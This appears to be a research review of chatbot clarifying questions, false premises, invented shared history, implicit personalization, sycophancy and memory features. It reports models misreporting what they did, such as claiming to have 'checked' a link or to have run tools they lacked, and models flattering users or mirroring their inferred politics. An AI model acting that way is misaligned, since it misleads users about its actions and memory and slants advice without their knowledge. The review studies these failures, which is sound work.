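*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2023 experiment. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra transcripts of real therapy sessions, cut off just before the therapist's next turn, and a system prompt that gave the model the role of a clinician. Another model sorted the replies into ten categories that psychologists had helped to define.

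The models sought information in 64.4% of their turns, compared with 27.4% for the human therapists. They reflected, validated or paraphrased what the patient had said in 18.2% of turns, compared with 56.6% for the therapists. The categories are broader than those used in 2023, but the models had gone from asking too few questions to asking too many, and they still acknowledged too little of what the patient said. They often kept probing after the patient had given enough detail to move on.

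When the models ran whole sessions with a simulated patient, questions fell to 46% of turns and reflection rose to 45%. Describing the ten categories in the system prompt changed little, but requiring the models to choose a category through a software tool before each reply roughly halved their average distance from the human pattern.

A model playing a therapist may ask questions only because therapists do. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) found something similar when models interviewed a simulated user about software the user wanted built. Every model tested, including GPT-5.2, asked many exploratory questions but few that clarified what the user had already said.

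On ordinary requests, models still mostly answer without asking what the user means. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When asked for an answer, the models typically gave one more than 95% of the time and asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old, and the prompt called for an answer, as some production prompts do. Still, failure to recognize the ambiguity can't fully explain why the models so rarely asked for clarification.

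*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on programming tasks with unclear requirements. Nearly all the models asked fewer questions than the tasks needed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far fewer. Letting it reason before replying improved its code but made it ask slightly fewer questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more, but many of its questions didn't address the important gaps in the requirements.

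People make many assumptions too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 dialogues in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. When a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to two places, the human builders never asked which. They built something, checked with "like that?", and fixed it if necessary. Llama 3.3 70B, which was instructed to ask whenever something was unclear, asked about five of the 16 such phrases. The human builders did ask when the task was missing a detail, such as the colour of the blocks. Guessing is reasonable when the other person can see the guess and a mistake takes seconds to undo. A chatbot's guess about the user is often harder to see, because it may show only in what the reply leaves out.

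A guess does less harm if the model drops it once corrected. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked on a task with an AI partner. The AI often kept its old assumptions after a correction, and often failed to clarify even when the person asked it to. When the person and the AI could not see the same view, people put less effort into sorting out misunderstandings, although the researchers had expected them to put in more.

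Khebour and Krishnaswamy use a scoring rule, rather than human behaviour, as the standard for when to ask. In their test, a shopping assistant must work out which item a customer means. It gains a point for the right item, loses one for the wrong item and loses a tenth of a point for each question. If the customer could mean either of two jackets, guessing scores zero on average, while asking a question that settles the matter leads to a score of 0.9. If the customer could mean only one jacket, asking just lowers the score. In 1,701 of the 2,483 test cases the right number of questions was zero, so an assistant that rarely asks may be behaving well, depending on which cases it asks in.

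Clarifying questions can also lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before answering. Those people felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including answers with a planted mistake. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then respect that preference but miss the user's one-week deadline. Participants were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than in a part it hadn't.

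## Tests with false history and loaded questions

Users make false assumptions too, and a chatbot can go along with them or question them. Suppose someone opens a new session with a chatbot that has no memory feature and types, "I switched to the flour you recommended last week, and now my starter smells of nail varnish. Should I throw it out?" The chatbot could reply in three ways:

1. "Rye often does that at first. Keep going, as I said, and the smell will fade."
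2. "I didn't recommend any flour. We have never spoken before."
3. "I can't see an earlier conversation, so I don't know which flour that was. Could you tell me? A smell like nail varnish usually means the starter is hungry, so feed it before you give up on it."

The first reply makes up a recommendation. The user may have switched to spelt, in which case advice about rye is no help. "As I said" also leads them to believe the chatbot remembers a conversation it cannot read.

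The second reply sounds more careful but has no more support, because an empty context shows only that the model has nothing to read. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that a chat product can keep information outside the model, such as in logs and user profiles, and copy only selected items into the context. Last week's conversation may still be in the company's logs and the user's list of past chats without any of it reaching the model. A user who sees it there will know that "we have never spoken" is false.

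The third reply is usually right because it makes claims only about what the model can read. It leaves open whether the conversation happened. The user is in a better position to know that, although they may be thinking of a different chatbot. Accommodation does little harm here as long as the model accepts that some conversation took place but doesn't act as if it knows what was said.

If the product lets the model search past chats, the model should search them before asking the user about them. Sometimes the earlier advice doesn't matter. Someone who writes "Thanks for the flour tip last week. How hot should the oven be?" needs an oven temperature, and asking which tip they meant would be an over-correction.

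### Users who mention an earlier chat

Some real users have sent messages like this one. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 Python-related conversations in WildChat for requests that assumed abilities the chatbot lacked. The WildChat service ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and had no accounts or memory, so the model could never read an earlier session. Language models flagged likely cases and people checked them. In eight conversations, the user referred to an earlier chat without pasting in its contents.

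The replies varied. One user asked to be reminded of a system message they had written earlier, and the chatbot explained that it kept nothing between conversations and would need the message again. Another asked it to redo "the previous programming problem", and it requested the details without mentioning that it had no memory of it. A third said their laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics, and the chatbot answered, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" That conversation may well have happened, but the chatbot could not read it.

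Eight conversations are too few to give a rate, and the screening may have missed others. For more common misconceptions, O'Brien and colleagues found that the chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in 63% of the conversations where users wanted a picture or other non-text output, but in only 25% of those where users expected it to read a web page. Part of the gap comes from the labelling rules, which left out users who seemed happy to receive code that would draw the picture. The researchers also suggest that a text-only chatbot can't easily fake a picture but can easily write as if it had read a page. It can at least as easily write as if it remembered a past conversation.

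### Loaded political questions

A loaded question presupposes something false. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) built such questions from a German voting-advice tool that records where parties stand on 38 policy claims. One question was whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. The party does not want this, but the word "discovered" presupposes that it does.

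For each claim, the researchers also asked two direct questions, one where the right answer was yes ("Is it true that the party opposes this?") and one where it was no. They put 882 loaded and 294 direct questions to three models, three times each, in German and with no instruction to check the premise. Seven annotators then judged whether each reply to a loaded question accepted the false claim, rejected it or left the matter unclear. Replies such as "I don't know" counted as rejections.

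| Lachenmaier and colleagues | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded questions: accepted the false claim | 41.4% | 31.3% | 64.1% |
| Loaded questions: unclear | 20.5% | 48.1% | 25.5% |
| Loaded questions: rejected the false claim | 38.1% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Direct questions answered correctly, right answer yes | 89.5% | 52.7% | 80.1% |
| Direct questions answered correctly, right answer no | 63.6% | 50.2% | 43.1% |

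Llama did little better than chance on the direct questions, so its trouble with the loaded ones may be mostly a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o often answered the direct questions correctly but still failed to reject the false claim in the loaded ones. When it had answered all six direct questions about a claim correctly, it rejected the loaded version all three times in only 53% of cases. When it had answered only two or three of the six correctly, which suggests it was guessing, it most often accepted the falsehood all three times (41% of cases).

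Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models copy the human habit of saving face, which here means not contradicting people when it might embarrass them. The results on direct questions fit this idea, since GPT-4o and Mistral did much better when the right answer was yes, but a simple tendency to say yes would produce the same gap. The researchers also collected replies to loaded questions with true presuppositions but did not analyse them. Comparing these with the replies to false presuppositions might have helped to separate the two explanations.

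The cases where GPT-4o was guessing are the most similar to the "last week" message, because a model without access to past chats has no information about them. But users have more authority on whom they talked to last week than on what the CDU/CSU wants. Taking their word that an earlier chat happened is therefore a smaller mistake than accepting a false claim about a party.

Newer models do better on false premises, though on a different test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (a published report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that models handled false premises honestly at rates of 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80% for Mythos Preview.

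### Questions about things the user never said

Benchmarks for memory features include questions like the flour question, but about the user's own history, which doesn't contain the answer. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions, each with a long record of invented chats between a user and an assistant. The chats reveal facts in passing, so a user asking about car insurance might mention a new car. For 30 of the questions, the researchers changed the premise so that it no longer matched the record. If the user had described a trip to Lisbon, for instance, such a question might ask what they ate in Porto. The model should abstain by saying it doesn't have the information.

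In 2024, GPT-4o answered 61% of all 500 questions correctly when it had to read a record of about 115,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports much higher scores for a system that searches the record and gives a model up to 16 of the chats to read. Chanhnourack's company makes the system and tuned it on these questions, which probably inflated the totals.

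| Chanhnourack: model reading the selected chats | Correct, of 500 | Correct abstentions, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, two runs | 479 and 475 | 27 and 25 |
| Grok 4.6, two runs | 476 and 474 | 26 and 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 474 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 471 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 465 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 436 | 29 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest total in the table but the best abstention score, so a model that recalls facts well won't necessarily notice when they're missing. *Ground Truth First* (2026) found a similar pattern among memory systems. The most accurate one made up the fewest answers overall, but when it was wrong, it almost never abstained. It gave a specific wrong answer in 94% of those cases, compared with 63% for the least accurate system.

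With only 30 questions, a score of 27 is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%, so small differences between scores mean little. The choice of judge model matters even more. GPT-4o accepted 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 answers as correct abstentions in its first run, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted only 20 of the same answers. A third judge, GLM-5.3, rejected five that GPT-4o had accepted. Chanhnourack found that some of the disputed answers had corrected the false premise and then answered anyway. Whether that is a fault depends on the answer. The third reply about the starter also points out what is missing and then gives advice, and a strict judge might mark it down.

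One of the ordinary questions shows how a flat denial can be false. The user asks how many different doctors they visited, and the record of 45 chats mentions three. An earlier version of the system gave the model only ten chats, none of which mentioned a doctor. The model answered that there was no record of any visits, which was true of those ten chats but not of the user's full history. When a wider search found the right chats, the model answered correctly.

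Too much doubt also leads models to miss correct answers. When Chanhnourack ran Grok 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, its total fell from 476 to 461 in the first run. The model, rather than the judge, caused 16 of the losses, and 15 of those looked like excessive scepticism, such as abstaining when the record contained the answer. Its abstention scores hardly changed, at 27 and 26. The run also used different software and gave the model access to tools, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the drop.

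Few memory benchmarks reward abstention, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026). *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) includes questions about the assistant's own earlier advice, such as which project management tool it recommended, and separate questions about details that nobody gave. A question about a recommendation the assistant never made would combine the two and be very similar to the flour message. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is less similar to that message than its predecessor, LongMemEval, was. It tests whether software agents can learn how to use particular websites. Some of its questions have false premises, but these concern how a site works, not what a user said. The best system answered 72.5% of all 451 questions correctly.

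A missing fact is more dangerous when the model is about to act on it. In *ToolHaystack*, Kwak, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models long conversations that ended with a request requiring a tool, such as one that makes bookings. Some of the conversations never mentioned a detail the tool needed. No model handled more than 32% of these cases correctly. GPT-4o handled about 21%, compared with 83% on short conversations that supplied everything. When the missing detail was easy to notice, general-purpose models made most of their mistakes by filling in values that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Telling five of the models to reason step by step lowered their scores in eight of ten comparisons. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones seem better at noticing gaps. Anthropic's system card describes a test of 500 prompts that referred to a missing attachment or left a placeholder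 unfilled. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of them, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model.

### What users do when the chatbot is visibly wrong

If the model does invent something, the user has to correct it. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, collected 24 WildChat conversations in which users noticed an error and pursued it over several turns. Some users contradicted the chatbot using what they already knew, and others tested it with a question they could already answer. Some suggested an explanation and asked the chatbot to confirm it, for example by asking whether it had hallucinated or deceived them. Others only complained.

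The thesis takes its title from a user's complaint. The user wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop and kept getting links that didn't work. When the user complained, the chatbot apologized and wrote that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal calls this performative accountability. When a user treats the chatbot as answerable for a mistake, it produces something that sounds like an explanation, although it has no memory of why it wrote the earlier reply. A user who asks why the chatbot wrote "as we discussed" may therefore get another invented event as the explanation.

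Erdal chose these conversations because the users persisted, so the sample doesn't show how often people object and how often they leave, as several of the BlenderBot students did.

### Accepting a false past and volunteering one

In the loaded-question and memory tests, the researchers put a false premise or a gap into the prompt and scored the model's response. A model could pass every one of these tests and still write "as we discussed" to a stranger who had said nothing about the past. It is also possible that a model that never brings up a shared past unprompted will go along with one that a user mentions.

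"Since I last checked" is different, because the user had not mentioned any earlier check. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar case in which a user asked the chatbot to test its code if it could, and the chatbot claimed to have tried it on another website. Anthropic measured this kind of invention with another 500 prompts, which called for tools the model didn't have. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided pretending in only 26%, and earlier models often wrote out a fake command and its fake result. Claude Mythos Preview avoided pretending in 85%.

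Models in these tests readily claimed to have done things they hadn't, at least when a request or complaint called for such a claim. This makes it more plausible that a model would say "as we discussed" unprompted, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Measuring the frequency would require ordinary first messages with no false history, such as the question about how long a starter keeps in the fridge.

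## Experiments on assuming the user's views and identity

A chatbot can presume things about a user without mentioning any shared past. For example, if someone asks how to keep a sourdough starter in a dorm fridge, the chatbot might infer from "dorm" that the user is a student and recommend cheap flour. The user could see and reject the assumption if the chatbot wrote "since you're on a student budget". Without that explanation, the user would have no way of knowing that someone with an ordinary kitchen would get different advice.

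When a model makes assumptions about the user without saying so, researchers call it implicit personalization. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) defines this as inferring the user's background from nuances in the prompt and changing the reply to fit, possibly without the user being aware of either step. To detect it, researchers send a model the same request many times, changing only a cue such as a name, a dialect or a hobby.

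### From a few cues to a picture of the user

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, examined the internals of three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). They built 14,000 artificial conversations from templates in which a user mentions a food, drink, hobby or character trait and asks for advice. Some of these items were neutral, such as bread, while others were ones that stereotypes link to one group, such as miso soup for Asian people. In many of the conversations, the user never stated an age, gender, race or social class.

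The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute of the user from the numbers a model computes internally. Gemma's probe labelled the user Asian 7.4% of the time in neutral conversations and 98.8% of the time when the user kept mentioning stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%.

Probe readings are noisy, and Gemma's became more random as neutral conversations went on. They also show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so the researchers asked the models questions as well. When asked "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers for any group. But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, though it could have asked which culture the user meant.

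Users can partly correct a model's assumptions about them by saying who they are. All three models largely retained what users said about themselves at the start. But when users then mentioned hobbies associated with another gender, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time, and Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender more often in stories and recommendations.

### How much the answers change

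Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, measured how cues about a user's race or gender affect the advice models give. The cue was a first name, a past chat, a rewording in African American English or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male". They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking about symptoms, starting salaries and employment or other legal problems. They chose questions whose right answer didn't depend on race or gender.

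The type of cue affected the answers more than the group it pointed to. With the same type of cue, the answers for Black and White users changed in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.98). For the same group with different types of cue, the correlation was only about 0.66. If the direction shown by the majority of cues is taken as correct, an audit that used only one type would have got the direction of the racial difference wrong in about a third of cases.

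The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from explicit labels, 9% to 36% of the time from names and less than 2% of the time from past chats. The salary it recommended differed by about $1,239 between users it took to be Black and users it took to be White, while the race the researchers had tried to signal made no significant difference of its own. GPT-5.2's guesses had no measurable effect on its answers to the health and legal questions.

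OLMo never guessed from the dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with the dialect than any other model's did. The wording itself must have affected the answers, so a changed answer doesn't prove that a model has assumed something about the user.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of cue to a user's identity across seven models. For each type, the study tested 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or ethnicity and counted those in which answers differed significantly between groups. There were significant differences in one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a chat history written by a real person, and in 20 when the user's own message stated their identity explicitly. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat such a statement as a sign that the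 user wants it taken into account.

That reading is often fair, but a stated age doesn't justify every assumption associated with it. When the cue stated the user's age, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people, perhaps because they assumed longer experience. If so, this would be inferred expertise in Horrocks's scheme.

The weak effect of names may be partly due to the tasks, most of which allowed only a yes, a no or a number as an answer. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that models make cultural assumptions from names, which a chatbot can get from a CV or a memory feature. Names probably matter more in replies with room for cultural detail, such as gift lists or dinner menus.

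### Agreeing with a view and guessing one

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user or mirror the user's views. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) repeats the usual explanation, that raters prefer agreeable answers during training and the model generalizes from them. If a user writes "I think rent control is a mistake" and the model agrees, it may be flattering them, but it isn't assuming their view, because they stated it. If the user says only that they are a retired farmer and the model argues against rent control to please them, it has to guess what they think first.

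*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two behaviours separately. The researchers gave 13 models short news items on 450 political questions and asked for comment. Some prompts added a description of the user's political group, some an opinion in the user's voice, and some both. Three judge models scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers compared each score with the score for the reply to the news item alone.

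All 13 models shifted when given only the group description. But the models that shifted most in response to a group tended to shift least in response to an opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between its shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users was 4.6 points with a group description and 10.3 with an opinion. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points with a group description, while opinions pushed it slightly the opposite way. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's response to group descriptions.

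Some models even gave more weight to the user's group than to what the user said. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost seven points to the right.

These shifts are probably larger than those a user's job or hobby would cause. The descriptions came from a Pew Research Center typology of American voters, and one of them calls its group "Republican-aligned", which leaves a model little to guess about the user's politics. The judge models' scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on a sample of 100 replies).

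Models may also make assumptions about users when the prompt doesn't describe them. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave American survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and varied only one introductory line. They compared each answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans on 500 questions that divide the parties. For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

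| What the asker said | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about themselves | 70–77% | 75% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe an asker who had said nothing about themselves, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. That guess has some support, since few other people send chatbots multiple-choice survey questions, but the guess about which answer this person wants has much less. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models' answers lean left partly because they are tailored to an imagined academic.

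One line about the asker's party clearly changes the answers. The evidence from asking models what the asker wants is weaker, because a model has to guess something and may name the answer it was about to give. If the models had been trying to please an academic, introducing the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American should have changed their answers considerably. When the researchers tried this, the answers moved by about 0.03 on the study's scale, compared with 0.47 when they introduced the asker as a conservative Republican.

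Wrong guesses about why someone is asking can also lead to flattery. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) studied the assumptions models state about people who ask questions like "am I in the wrong?" The most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". Adjusting the internal representations linked to these assumptions changed how sycophantic the replies were, which is good evidence that the assumptions help to cause the flattery. The paper also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person, so a model that has learned from human conversation may comfort someone who wanted an objective answer.

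### Two weeks of real use

Most of these experiments use invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues instead recruited 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. On average, students sent 90 messages over ten different days, on topics including writing, coursework, health and cooking. MIT News brought the study wider attention in February 2026 with its article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*.

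The researchers then used these conversations as context for new requests and measured two kinds of sycophancy. The first, agreement sycophancy, is excessive agreement or flattery. They took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and had ChatGPT rewrite them as questions any student might ask. In one, the user leaves a friend stranded in an airport overnight and goes to a hotel. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

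Each of five models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile that a model had extracted from that history. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points from the first.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | With chat history | With stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
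| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, while the chat history did not. Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. The result for Llama is less certain because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the chat histories, and the researchers had to leave those out.

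They also tried filling the context with chats that contained nothing about the student. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In the two models where they could check, sycophancy did not vary significantly with how accurately the model could describe the student's personality. Much of the extra agreement therefore seems to come from a long context or an instruction to personalise, rather than from information about what the student wanted to hear.

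The second kind, perspective sycophancy, means mirroring the user's outlook. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with the student's chat history and once without. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own political views on a four-point scale, without knowing which explanation used their history. The researchers didn't test stored profiles in this experiment.

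On average, the chat history made no significant difference to how closely the explanations matched the student's views. The match depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. The researchers asked each model for its best guess, and the students rated Claude's guess at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%. When the guess was very accurate, explanations were closer to the student's views than when the model offered no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

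The effects are modest and come from 38 students. The study did not randomize whose politics a model could guess, so students who discussed politics with the chatbot may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their ratings. Still, mirroring depended on a correct guess, whereas agreement could rise without the model learning anything about the user.

### The case for and against silent inference

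Inference can make a reply more useful, as when a chatbot skips the basics for a baker who uses technical terms correctly. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) treats inferring needs and preferences as often integral to personalisation, even when sensitive information is involved. It evaluates a sensitive inference by whether it is necessary for the purpose or something the user would reasonably expect.

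A defender of silent inference could add that a chatbot that announced every guess would be tiresome and sometimes offensive. Few people want a recipe that opens with "as you're probably a woman over 60". People also adjust to strangers without saying so, for example by speaking more slowly to someone who seems to be struggling with the language.

But a stranger can usually see that adjustment and react to it. Researchers find the effect in chatbots by comparing thousands of answers, but a user sees only one. Fu and colleagues' judges also looked for signs of bias, such as treating one position as the only defensible one. They found such signs in 18% of replies to the news item alone, 38% when the user had stated an opinion and 30% when the prompt gave only the user's group. A reply based on a guess can therefore favour one side while looking fairly balanced, which gives the user less reason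 to object.

Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea are heart attack symptoms for many women, though they wouldn't signal an emergency for most men. A chatbot that inferred the user's sex to tailor its advice might mistake a woman for a man because of her hobbies and leave out the warning, and she wouldn't know that the advice had depended on a guess. It would be safer to ask, or to include the warning for everyone.

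A model's unstated guesses about a user, like the Minecraft builders' guesses, are easiest to defend when mistakes are easy to see and undo. If a wrong guess would change important advice, the model should ask, cover both possibilities or state its assumption.

However, models may not be reliable enough to label their own guesses. When Sun and colleagues asked 12 models to check their own claims about fictional users, Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge model classed 48.7% of them as unsupported. The models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, though this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models. Individual models were somewhat better at identifying which of their own claims were weakest.

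### Whether a model claims to know what it has inferred

Few of these experiments could detect a model stating its guess about the user. Tonneau and colleagues allowed only a yes, a no or a number, and most of Weeber and colleagues' tasks were similar. Törnberg and Schimmel asked for a letter. The models in Jain and colleagues' study did describe the students' politics and personality, but only because the researchers asked them to guess, and the models often declined to guess at politics.

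The best evidence comes from Neplenbroek and colleagues. The models they tested almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly, but sometimes relied on it in a story. This suggests that models infer more than they state, at least about race and gender, where safety training may discourage them from answering. They may be less careful about harmless subjects. These studies don't show how often a model would tell someone who mentions a dorm fridge that they are on a student budget.

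Stopping a model from stating an assumption about the user also doesn't necessarily stop it from making one. When Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to push their models' internal representation of the user towards "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in stories and recommendations. Fu and colleagues instructed models not to mention the user's persona or social category, but the models' answers still shifted. A first-meeting instruction could likewise remove phrases like "since you're a conservative" but leave the slant in the answer, and the user would then lose the one visible sign that the model had made an assumption.

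## What assistants with memory do, and how users react

An assistant with a memory feature can know things about a returning user. "As we discussed" may then be accurate, and treating the user as a stranger would be an over-correction. The support test still applies, but the assistant can now fail it either by claiming more than its notes support or by relying on notes that go beyond what the user said.

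### How an earlier chat gets into a new one

Suppose someone spends an evening in March asking a chatbot about rye bread, then opens a new session in June to ask for birthday present ideas for a sister. Whether the chatbot brings up bread again depends largely on how its memory feature works.

Some products keep a profile of the user. During or after the March chat, a model writes short notes such as "User bakes rye bread". When the June session opens, software puts the notes into the context before the user's first message, and the model reads them each time it replies. The notes can affect the list of presents even if the user doesn't mention bread.

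Other products search past chats on request, so the June session starts with no information about the user. If the user writes "find the rye recipe we talked about", the model sends a search query, the software returns matching passages from March, and the model reads them before answering. Bread doesn't come up in the conversation about presents unless a search returns a passage about it. But a search can miss the right chat, and the model may then wrongly tell the user that the conversation never happened.

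Either design can also let users see and edit the stored information. Someone who finds "User sells bread" in a list of notes can delete it before it leads to advice about running a bakery. This helps only people who check the list, and only if the list is complete.

Claude's memory began in 2025 with search. Each session started blank, and Claude looked through earlier chats only when the user asked. Anthropic later added a profile, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes its old and new versions. In the old version, software summarized the user's chats every 24 hours and added the summary to every new chat outside a project. Claude now saves notes by topic during a chat, so if the user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next session starts with the new date. Users on paid plans can still ask Claude to search earlier chats.

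ChatGPT's memory started as saved notes and moved towards a profile that updates itself. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version saved notes only on a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes went out of date and could conflict. OpenAI's example, included in Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*, was one note about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that drew on the user's past chats without waiting for a request. The version launched in June 2026 also revises notes as time passes, so an upcoming trip becomes a past one.

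### What the products store and show

The table summarizes the current designs as the companies describe them. The ChatGPT column comes from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The Gemini column combines Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* with Venkatachary's paper *Building Personal Intelligence* (2026). Personal Intelligence is the feature that connects Gemini to Google apps such as Gmail and Photos.

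| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can draw on | Past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Saved topics, and past chats through search | Saved info, past chats, connected Google apps such as Gmail and Photos |
| What the user can inspect | A summary that may leave things out, plus saved memories in some versions | A list of all saved topics | A list of saved info |
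| Signs of use in a chat | A list of sources under some replies, possibly incomplete | Visible searches, with links to the old chats | A "Your saved info" label, occasionally wrong |
| Sensitive subjects | Can appear in memory if the user shares them | Not saved unless the user turns this on | The model aims not to make unprompted assumptions about them |

These signs matter because a fact in the assistant's notes isn't common ground until the user has reason to think the assistant has it. A link to the old chat provides that reason and lets the user check what they said. An incomplete list of sources does both only for the sources it includes.

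ChatGPT can remember a name the user gives it, but OpenAI says it may also use the name on the account when that seems relevant. It could therefore greet someone by a name they never typed in a chat. ChatGPT would have a basis for using that name, but the user may reasonably wonder where it came from.

Deleting a chat can cause a similar surprise, because in both ChatGPT and Claude the notes made from it can remain. The baker could delete the March chat, see rye flour among the gift ideas in June, and have no way to look up what they had said. ChatGPT also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces references to a fact but leaves the original chat or file in place. Going by the experiments on hidden assumptions, a fact may still affect a model's answer after the model stops mentioning it.

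Leaving things out of memory has drawbacks too. Claude doesn't store health information by default, so a user with a gluten allergy may have to mention it every time they ask for a recipe. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses that allergy as an example of why someone might let Claude store health information.

OpenAI illustrates the benefits of memory with pairs of replies. In one pair, the user asks what to buy for their underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist covering several brands. With memory, it first names the user's camera, housing and two flashes, then recommends a compatible part. Naming the equipment is a good way to use memory, because a user who has since sold the camera would immediately notice the mistake.

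In another example, OpenAI describes a user who likes wildlife photography, hotels with strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. ChatGPT's plan for Singapore follows these preferences, but it also steers the user away from crowded food halls "because you dislike cramped solo seating". A reader can't tell from the reply whether that dislike was in the user's notes or the model stretched the preference for quiet dinners.

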